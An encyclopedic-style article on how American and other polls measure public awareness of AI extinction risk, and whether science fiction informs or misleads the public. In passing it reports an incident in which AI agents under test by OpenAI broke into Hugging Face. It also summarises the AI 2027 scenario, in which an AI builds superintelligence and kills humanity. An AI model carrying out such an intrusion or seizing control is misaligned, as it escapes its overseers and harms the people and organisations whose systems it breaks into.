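# Public awareness of AI risk and the role of science fiction

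## How public awareness of AI risk is measured and where it stands

Public awareness of AI risk is what people outside the field know, believe and feel about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The idea that machines might turn on their makers reached the public through fiction long before it reached politics. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers wipe out humanity, and the 1984 film *The Terminator* depicted a war against machines. Regular polling began much later, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Survey firms, universities and campaign groups started asking Americans what they feared from AI, and people began to argue about the results. Some say films and novels help the public understand the danger, while others say they mislead. Critics object that talk of future machines draws attention away from the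 harm software does now. People also disagree about whether warning the public does any good.

All sides in these disputes cite polls, but the results need careful interpretation. Between June and September 2026, American pollsters published figures ranging from 27% to 73% for what appears to be the same fear, that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Terms, and what respondents picture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies and researchers define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. "Advanced AI" covers both, along with systems approaching them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything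 important. Present harms are those caused by AI already in use, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs.

Surveys rarely define AI precisely, and what respondents picture can change their answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question without that phrase, and 48% expected more good than harm. The surveys also offered different answer options, and Monmouth's sample was smaller (805 people), so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the phrase.

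A survey's description of AI can also steer respondents toward everyday uses. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 after showing them a paragraph whose examples included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces and services that recommend music. Of these adults, 48.6% placed the risk to society in the top two of five grades, and 24.1% placed the risk to themselves there. The summary calls these two grades "very or extremely" risky, while the table labels them "mostly" and "very", a discrepancy that matters because answers on this subject are sensitive to wording. Because respondents had been given examples such as music services, their answers are weak evidence of how they view the risk of extinction.

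### Awareness, concern and salience

Awareness, in the narrow sense used for these polls, means naming AI as a possible cause of extinction without a prompt. Only an open question can measure it, because showing respondents a list that includes AI would prompt them. Concern means saying one is worried about AI when asked about it, so a closed question with a scale is enough. Salience is how high people rank AI among the issues that matter to them or decide their vote, so pollsters have to measure it relative to other issues.

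People can believe AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Concern is the hardest measure to interpret. Rethink Priorities pointed out that when a pollster asks how concerned people are that AI might end the human race, respondents may be reporting how probable the outcome seems, how terrible it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mix of these. Its researchers therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI in daily life and how likely they thought extinction was.

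Prompted questions are still useful. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) surveyed about 1,500 adults in Great Britain and compared free recall with ratings of a supplied list. The researchers thought the choice between them depends on what one wants to find out. Free recall shows what is already on people's minds, while ratings show what people think of a danger once it has been pointed out to them, which is often what a government or a campaigner needs to know.

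### The Observatory's open question

The main series of American surveys on awareness of AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to get existential risk into public debate. It uses Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit adults in the United States who speak fluent English. It asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" among the three counts as aware, but an answer of "technology" is not enough.

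The rule is easy to apply but can misclassify people. It counts someone who dreads AI as unaware if they rank it fourth, behind nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and it counts someone who finds extinction far-fetched as aware if they write "robots" just to fill the third line. A new war or epidemic could also lower the figure by pushing AI out of some people's top three, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

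These are the results so far, with the change between consecutive waves and its margin of error, assuming 300 people answered each time.

| Wave | Share naming AI | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The last row shows how the margins are calculated. With 300 respondents in each wave, 72 people named AI in December 2025 and 102 did in August 2026. For two shares p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). Here that is √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 0.037. Multiplying by 1.96, for the customary 95% confidence, gives a margin of 7.2 points. The rise is therefore 10 points, give or take about 7, or roughly 3 to 17 points.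 By the same calculation, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, and the first change in the series is barely larger than its margin. The rise over the whole series, 27 points give or take 6, is far too large to be due to chance.

It is uncertain whether every wave had 300 respondents. The Observatory states "n=300" only once, in describing its method, and gives no count for each wave. Its August post lists five results but still refers to four surveys, a leftover from the December text, so the sentence about sample size may be a leftover too. If each of the last two waves had only 150 respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points, which is larger than the rise.

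The Observatory also suggests, more speculatively, that awareness has been growing faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. The raw numbers are consistent with this. Awareness rose 5 points in the four months to April 2023 and 10 points in the eight months to August 2026, which is 1.25 points a month in both periods, compared with 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025. But the margins of error on these rates overlap heavily and there are only five data points, so the acceleration is only a reasonable guess.

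Margins of error cover only random sampling error, not differences between people who join Prolific and people who don't. If regular Prolific users read more about AI than other Americans, or encounter it repeatedly in paid surveys, the Observatory's estimated level of awareness will be too high, and a larger sample from the same website would not fix this. The panel also leaves out adults who are offline or not fluent in English.

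Other pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Rethink Priorities also used Prolific, but adjusted its results statistically to represent American adults and dropped people who failed attention checks. The Observatory mentions neither step. Weighting also makes estimates less precise. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel, whose organisers select members at random instead of waiting for volunteers. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 2.7 points, but Annenberg reports 3.5 because weighting multiplied the variance of its estimates by 1.67 (the design effect). Applying the same factor to the Observatory's last two waves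 would widen the margin on the 10-point rise from 7.2 to about 9.3 points, still slightly smaller than the rise itself.

The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants do not take the questions seriously and some answers contradict themselves. It does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It wants the number to rise because it believes that higher awareness makes regulation more likely, and its staff decide which free-text answers count. It offers the data to anyone who asks.

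The series is evidence that awareness is rising, because the same crude question, put to the same kind of panel, has returned a higher figure each time. It is weaker evidence of how people feel. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 results for the Observatory, concluded that an appreciable minority of the public was concerned about existential risk from AI. That may well be true, but the answers don't establish it. Respondents had to list three items, so those who named AI had the idea in mind but may not worry about it.

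The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 media study, *AI x-risk in the news*, separately recorded whether participants named AI as a cause of extinction, what percentage chance they gave it, and how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10.

A little evidence on the open question comes from outside the United States. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, gives the Observatory's results up to 2024 as 15% in the United States and 19% in both the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. If those samples also had about 300 people each, the 4-point difference could easily be sampling error. The safest reading is that awareness was about the same in all three countries.

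### The prompted polls of 2026

Most of the year's headlines came from closed questions. Besides The Argument's poll, four polls from September and October deal directly with extinction or losing control of AI. Politico commissioned one from the London firm Public First, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents the broadcaster's own poll with YouGov. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published its poll results as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The poll's dates and sample size come from a news summary, Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Associated Press reporters described the agency's poll with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in the Los Angeles Times' *Most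 Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults online, ±2.2 | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
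| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Worry that AI acts on its own to harm people, or that people use it for harm | Most worry about AI acting alone, more about people using it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
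| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published in October | U.S. adults | Speed of development; importance of government keeping AI under human control | 64% too fast; about 8 in 10 extremely or very important |

The AP-NORC question should not be grouped with the others, as it often is, because people can want the government to keep AI under human control and still expect it to do so easily. The 64% who find development too fast may be thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or a nearby data center. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the reporters interviewed, named job loss as his first worry and then also mentioned *Terminator*. A "too fast" answer does not show whether a respondent has one of these concerns or both.

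Quinnipiac's 73% is similarly ambiguous, because people concerned about human survival could be worried about how people use AI or about what AI does on its own. When the pollsters asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% had no opinion. The CBS News result points the same way. A good part of the 73% may therefore have in mind a terrorist or hostile government using AI, which is a recognised route to catastrophe but not the subject of most films about AI.

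### Why the figures run from 27% to 73%

Questions about likelihood and worry measure different things, so a consistent person can give answers that seem to conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten should tell The Argument that it is unlikely, but could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, because an unlikely disaster can still be worth worrying about.

The answer scales also explain a good deal of the spread. Quinnipiac's 73% combines "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers to a question about what AI "could potentially" do, which makes it easy to express concern. Politico's 63% (which The Express Tribune rounds up to about two-thirds) includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Counting only the firmer answers gives 27% likely in The Argument's poll, 37% almost certain or significant in Politico's, and 38% very concerned in Quinnipiac's. These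 answers are not equivalent, and where to cut each scale is a matter of judgement, but the range across four months of polling narrows from 46 points to 11.

The share of people who say they are concerned about AI depends heavily on the question format. Around the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as applied; 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% "cautious". A couple of weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had asked how concerned people were about AI on a four-step scale, and 80% said very or somewhat. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Sampling error cannot explain the 33-point difference. A mildly uneasy person could tick just "cautious" or "curious" on YouGov's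 list, but on Quinnipiac's scale had to either say they were at least somewhat concerned or deny it.

Some of the difference between the June and September results is probably a real change in opinion. The Argument finished its fieldwork on 3 June. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, had publicly called for slower development, and Quinnipiac referred to recent warnings about rogue AI agents when introducing its results. To separate the change in opinion from the effect of question wording, a pollster would have had to ask a new sample The Argument's question in September, or Quinnipiac's in June.

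Within a few weeks in the spring of 2023, several pollsters asked Americans about extinction, so differences between their results probably owe more to wording than to events. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. It also found that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The Observatory's open question that April gave 12%. YouGov, which set no time limit, found that 44% thought extinction by AI was very or somewhat likely and 46% were very or somewhat concerned about it. The figures for AI range from 4% to 46%, a spread of 42 points, which is nearly the size of the gap in 2026. This suggests that wording could produce most of the later gap, but doesn't prove that it did.

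The time limits in poll questions deserve more attention than they usually get. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the share more than doubled when the time limit went from 10 years to 50, and a question with no limit invites people to consider even the distant future. Neither The Argument's headline figure nor Politico's has a time limit.

People who say they are concerned about AI do not necessarily worry about it often. While 46% told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, 72% told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Daily worry was more closely associated with general expectations of harm than with belief in AI-caused extinction. The researchers guess that this is because losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction.

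People may also adjust their answers to avoid sounding unhinged or naive. Rethink Priorities tried to get around this by asking respondents to estimate what share of the population considered extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median estimate was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% of respondents said they held this view themselves. Respondents may have been holding back, or they may have overestimated how alarmed other people are, and the researchers could not tell which.

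Later in 2023, the same group published a follow-up, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, named after a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, had published that May. The researchers asked for probabilities but cautioned against trusting them too much, because people who answer in percentages do not necessarily fully understand what the percentages imply, and their answers may depend heavily on the question and the options offered.

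Opinions on AI are also not very settled. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Their answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so opinions were partly stable but shifted a good deal within four months. No pollster in the table above gives a comparable figure for opinions on extinction, which most respondents have presumably thought about less.

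The American figures suggest that about a third of an online panel now thinks of AI unprompted when asked about extinction, and that between a quarter and two-fifths of the public gives a firm answer when a pollster raises the danger directly. Clear majorities say they are at least somewhat concerned. It is a misreading to quote the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone, or the 27% as the share who care about the risk.

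### Present harms, and a poll from Russia

Many people are also concerned about present harms, and their answers are easier to interpret because the questions don't require an understanding of superintelligence. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on employment and 51% on the accuracy of news. Because the questions cover the next decade, the results combine harms already under way with harms people expect.

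In April 2026, Chapman University in California included questions about AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time, interviewing 1,221 adults online. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. More people (61.1%) feared corrupt government officials. Fear of AI's effect on politics was lower among weekly users of AI tools (46%) than among people who never use them (55%), but this doesn't show that using the tools reduces fear, since fearful people may avoid them.

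Polls outside the United States rarely use the same questions, so comparisons are rough. In the most recent one, conducted in Russia from 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling company Russian Field and the popular-science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. A report in the tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), gives 18% for "definitely justified", 41% for "rather justified" and 31% for exaggerated. (The newspaper writes that more than 60% found the fears justified, but its own figures add up to 59%.) The question presupposes that such fears exist and asks only whether they are justified, so it measures neither awareness nor personal worry. The total is close to Politico's 63%, but this is probably a coincidence because the wording is so different.

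Older people were more worried than younger people in Russia, but American polls found the opposite. In Russia, 49% of people under 30 found the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In the United States, an AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more concerned than those aged 60 and over. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4% of adults aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and above.

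## The case that science fiction leads people to take advanced AI seriously

Pollsters ask people what they fear from AI but seldom where those fears came from. Many came from films and novels, and some writers think this is a good thing. Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025), a blogger's guide to AI, says science fiction matters more "than Serious People will admit" because most of us are "aiming towards or away from things we read as teenagers".

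The argument is that science fiction helps people imagine human extinction, which is hard to picture because it has never happened. Stories also give people a common vocabulary. Someone can mention "Skynet", the military AI that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*, instead of explaining the idea at length. And a film holds people's attention for two hours, which is longer than most of them would spend on a paper about AI.

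David Kirby, a social scientist who studies scientists' work as film advisers, calls something similar the "WarGames effect", after the 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war. In MEL Magazine's oral history *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he says many scientists advise on films in the hope of frightening the public into supporting a cause. For example, he says people used to giggle at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth, but took it more seriously after *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, and public hearings followed. (The comet that astronomers watched crash into Jupiter four years earlier probably contributed.) Kirby adds a condition that matters for AI, which is that the story has to both frighten people and show them that they can still prevent the disaster, as the Ghost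 of Christmas Future does for Scrooge.

Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that the plots of Hollywood blockbusters had derailed the debate about AI, but granted that some science fiction had "greatly contributed to our understanding of AI behaviour and its risks".

### What has to happen between the story and the action

Fiction works as a gateway only if a person meets the idea in a story, keeps it in mind as a real possibility, later comes across a serious argument or an alarming event, and then studies the subject or does something about it. The share of an audience that completes every step is the product of the shares that continue at each one. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of a film's viewers keep the idea in mind as a possibility, a tenth of those later come across a serious argument or an alarming event, and a twentieth of those study the subject or act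 on it, then one viewer in a thousand completes every step (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001).

The gateway view can therefore be right even if most viewers don't change their minds. But the story has to make people who remember its idea more receptive to the later argument than people who hear that argument without having met the idea in a film. This part of the view has the least evidence behind it.

People almost certainly encounter the idea of advanced AI in fiction. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which researchers asked participants what the term AI brought to mind. Most participants described watching science fiction films.

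Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver in the AP-NORC report, shows how hard it is to tell whether a film made someone worry about AI. He told reporters that in *Terminator* "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "People relate to that," according to the Los Angeles Times. He used the film to explain a worry, but he may only have picked the easiest way to describe it to a reporter, and his remark was about what other people relate to. He also said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going, which is the opposite of the message Kirby thinks a useful story should leave behind.

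Researchers know much less about whether people keep the idea as a real possibility. Some recent evidence comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report on focus groups that rated scripted warnings about AI as they listened. In the first round, participants tended to treat warnings about future AI as conjecture or fearmongering. Before the second round, details emerged of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Engagious rewrote its script around the incident, which it described as "science fiction becoming science reality", and found the new version considerably more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

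The result both supports and complicates the gateway view. The first-round participants had presumably grown up with killer robots on screen, but this had not made the warnings plausible to them. The warnings became plausible only after an event. The films may still have prepared people to see what the event meant, but Engagious didn't test this, and people who had never seen such a film might have been just as horrified. The comparison between rounds is also imprecise because the new script dropped references to the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which had not worked on conservatives. Part of the gain may have come from that cut.

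### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best-documented case of a film reaching a government is that of *WarGames*, which Ronald Reagan watched at Camp David on the evening of 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, told MEL Magazine that he arranged the screening by calling the First Lady's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that everyone was silent at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

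On 8 June the president described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, much the same question. A week later Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose book *Dark Territory* is the main source for the exchange, traces a series of memos, working groups and studies from the question to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who has written about the film, says members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws.

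The screening, the president's interest and the directive are on record, and Weinberg separately confirms that Reagan brought the film up with congressmen. The claim that the government would not have acted without the film is an inference, though a fairly good one. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had warned the Defense Department about computer intrusion for years, and according to Bankston it had ignored him. Don Latham, the official who supplied Vessey's answer, had worked at the National Security Agency and already knew how vulnerable such systems were. The film seems to have led the president to ask about a problem that experts already understood. Latham or someone like him might have got a directive through eventually without it, but nobody can say when.

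Retellings have exaggerated the story a little. In a talk published by Knowledge at Wharton, Kaplan put the gap between Reagan's question and the directive at 10 months, while the dates in his own book make it 15. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the case as one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington". That is fair if it means that the film put a question on the agenda. Weinberg rejects the larger claim that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed those views long before, but he doesn't dispute the claim about computers.

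There is reason to be careful about applying this to AI, because the documented response to *WarGames* concerned the hacker who gets into a military network, rather than the machine that controls nuclear missiles and can't tell a game from a war. Lasker says the film's message was to keep humans in the loop, which concerns the machine. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised on the script, claims that the government also put more people in the loop afterwards, but he cites no document to support this.

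The other difference is that people who knew the systems could answer Reagan's question within days and tell him that outsiders could break in. A president who watched a film about superintelligence and asked whether it could really happen would get conflicting answers from experts, and it is much less clear what a week of checking would add.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, reporters told a similar story about Joe Biden. On 30 October 2023, he signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. The same day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The film's villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

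Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", "he saw plenty more to worry about". This doesn't show that the film started Biden's concern, because in the same interview Reed described him as already alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog and by software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

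Within days, retellings dropped the conditional. Fortune (2023), which had also carried the AP report, wrote on 1 November that the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*.

The timing counts against the stronger version. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order, including two each by the cabinet and the president's science advisers. In June, Biden told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain AI to him. The film did not reach American cinemas until 12 July. The AP report gives no date for the Camp David weekend, so he might have seen an early copy, but the White House was clearly already working on AI. Boak and O'Brien trace one part of the order, the labelling of AI-generated content, to the fake images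 and voices the president had seen rather than to the film.

The two presidents' stories differ because Reagan's question started a review, whereas Biden watched his film when one was already under way. The film may have made the danger more vivid to Biden or strengthened his resolve, but Reed's remark is also consistent with the film having had no effect.

### How people in the field say they got there

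Even if fiction rarely influences presidents, it might influence people who go on to study AI. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes interviews with twenty AI researchers working in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. One said that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Asimov's heroine Susan Calvin. Others used fiction to think through ethical questions or possible futures. Dillon found that shared reading helped bind the community together, and that one major AI research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks.

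She was also sceptical of claims that a work of fiction directly inspired a piece of science, writing that they are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. People like to credit Arthur C. Clarke's fiction with the communications satellite, for instance, but he proposed it in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945. She also worried that a shared canon written mostly by white British and American men could draw some people into the field but keep others out. The peer-reviewed version, *What AI researchers read*, calls the work a pilot study and offers its categories as a starting point for larger studies.

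These accounts describe people going into AI, which is different from taking its risks seriously, and fiction can encourage either. Educating Silicon notes that when people describe a good future with advanced AI, by far the most common answer is the Culture, the society in Banks's novels where AIs make the big decisions and life is mostly pleasant. A teenager who loves the Culture may grow up to build AI as fast as possible. One person can also have both responses. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *What Sci-Fi Can Teach Us About AI*, the Cornell mathematician Christopher Earls says that *Star Wars* led him to science as a child, and that he now worries about autonomous weapons like those in *Terminator*.

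The story that comes up most among people who work on AI risk is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a piece of fan fiction that reimagines Harry as a young scientist who tests spells by experiment. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14, read it four times in her teens, and found Yudkowsky's arguments about AI when she looked for his other writing.

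Her account follows the gateway sequence closely, except that she did not first encounter the danger of AI in the story, because HPMOR is about magic and the scientific method. The story interested her in its author, who had already made a serious argument about that danger. This suggests that a novel can bring people to the subject without depicting it, but it is little evidence about the influence of *The Terminator*.

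There is also survey evidence. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in what it calls longtermist work (efforts to improve the distant future, such as preventing extinction). Eli Rose, who ran the survey, read each person's account of how they first encountered effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) or related ideas such as existential risk from AI. He counted HPMOR as a separate route, and a somewhat larger share of his respondents had come through it than of respondents to a broader survey of the movement that year.

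Rose had to make judgement calls about what to credit. If someone read all of HPMOR after a friend mentioned it in passing, then spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong, Rose credited the book rather than the friend. He admitted this might be inconsistent. Another person played some part in 36% of first encounters, about ten percentage points more than the share he labelled as personal contact.

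Fiction looks like a modest influence in this group compared with other influences. When respondents named the few things that had affected them most, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to pieces of content and 10% to groups and online forums. Content includes all books and blog posts, so fiction can account for only part of the 15%. Yudkowsky's works ranked among the most influential items in the survey, but they include hundreds of essays as well as the novel. A film seen at age twelve could also have made someone more receptive to these ideas without appearing in the answers, because Rose asked how people encountered a particular set of ideas, not when they first imagined a dangerous machine.

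### *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027* combines a story and a serious argument, which usually reach people years apart. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Readers choose between an ending in which the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills humanity, and one in which the company slows down and people keep control. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the group put its detailed estimates of computing power, timelines and security in separate supplements.

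Besides holding attention, the form makes the argument easier to examine. Readers can easily agree with a general claim that AI might speed up AI research without thinking it through. An author who has to describe what happens in a given month must also decide who knows about it and why nobody stops it, so a doubtful reader can identify the month when the story stops being believable. The two endings also meet Kirby's condition, since one of them shows the disaster averted.

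But every detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less probable. If a story depends on ten developments, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet people may rate a detailed description as more likely than a vaguer one that already includes it, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were later, but a title with a date in it tends to obscure that distinction. Readers can learn something from the argument even if they reject much of the plot, but they may remember only the date.

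The most prominent reader in government was Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause either.

This is unusually direct evidence that a story about advanced AI reached someone with power, but it doesn't show that the story changed what he did. Vance's hesitation is almost exactly the dilemma that drives the plot of *AI 2027*. He may have taken it from the story, or he may already have had the same concern, as many people in Washington did. The administration did not follow the ending in which America slows down. According to the Los Angeles Times report from October 2026, Donald Trump was still resisting a slowdown because he was concerned that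 China would gain an advantage.

### The viewers nobody counts

Nearly all of this evidence starts with people who took AI seriously and works backwards to what they had read or watched. That method would turn up plenty of science fiction even if science fiction had no effect. For example, if 800 of 1,000 people have seen *The Terminator*, and 2% of both viewers and non-viewers later come to work on AI risk, the field gains 20 people, of whom 16, or 80%, had seen the film. Several may sincerely believe that it led them to the field. Testing that belief would require comparing the share of viewers who enter the field with the share of non-viewers who do, and neither can be calculated from interviews with people already in it.

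Rose describes his interview results as "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who started down the path and left it, or never started. Nonlinear, which published interviews on how researchers got into AI safety, warns that its sample is not random and may suffer from survivorship bias. The samples also leave out people whom a story put off. Rose's respondents were people who had stayed, but he noticed that they reported negative feelings more often about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's work.

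A shared cause could also produce the pattern. Joseph said that HPMOR "very much appeals to smart outsiders". A bright, bookish teenager interested in science is more likely than most to enjoy that kind of story and to end up reading about AI, whether or not one leads to the other.

According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT, and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The share would surely be higher now. The other 61% worked in the relevant field and had almost certainly seen films about rogue machines, yet they had not come across the main body of serious argument about the risk, or at least not under the name "alignment".

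Writing for Good Authority about a general population study, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young similarly reported that science fiction was linked to opposition to autonomous weapons only among its heaviest viewers. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research up to 2025, also concludes that the genre's influence depends heavily on context.

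Defenders of the gateway view reasonably reply that average effects are the wrong measure. If 50 million people see a film and it leads one in 100,000 of them to work on AI risk, that is 500 people, a large addition to a small field. In a survey experiment with 1,000 participants, the expected number of such people is 0.01, so researchers would almost certainly find nothing. A film can also matter by influencing a single powerful viewer, as Reagan's case shows. Every poll could miss effects this rare, even important ones, which also makes the claim very hard to check. A better test would recruit several thousand teenagers, randomly assign half of them to read a novel about advanced AI, offer everyone the same serious argument a year later, and count who reads it to the end.

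## The case that science fiction misleads people about AI

A film that gets people interested in AI is useful only if it leaves them with roughly the right idea of the danger. Many people who study or warn about advanced AI think films give viewers the wrong idea, and they usually cite *The Terminator*.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their identity. They want to be free from work, but fear becoming redundant. They want machines to satisfy their desires, but worry that people will then have no use for each other. They also hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them. Killer robots fall under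 only the last of these four fears.

Cave and Dihal also worked on the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, officials and others. It describes popular portrayals in the English-speaking West as "either exaggeratedly optimistic about what the technology might achieve, or melodramatically pessimistic". The project team thought both extremes did damage. Inflated hopes can create a bubble that destroys public confidence when it bursts. False fears can lead governments to overregulate, or to spend years on rules that will never be needed.

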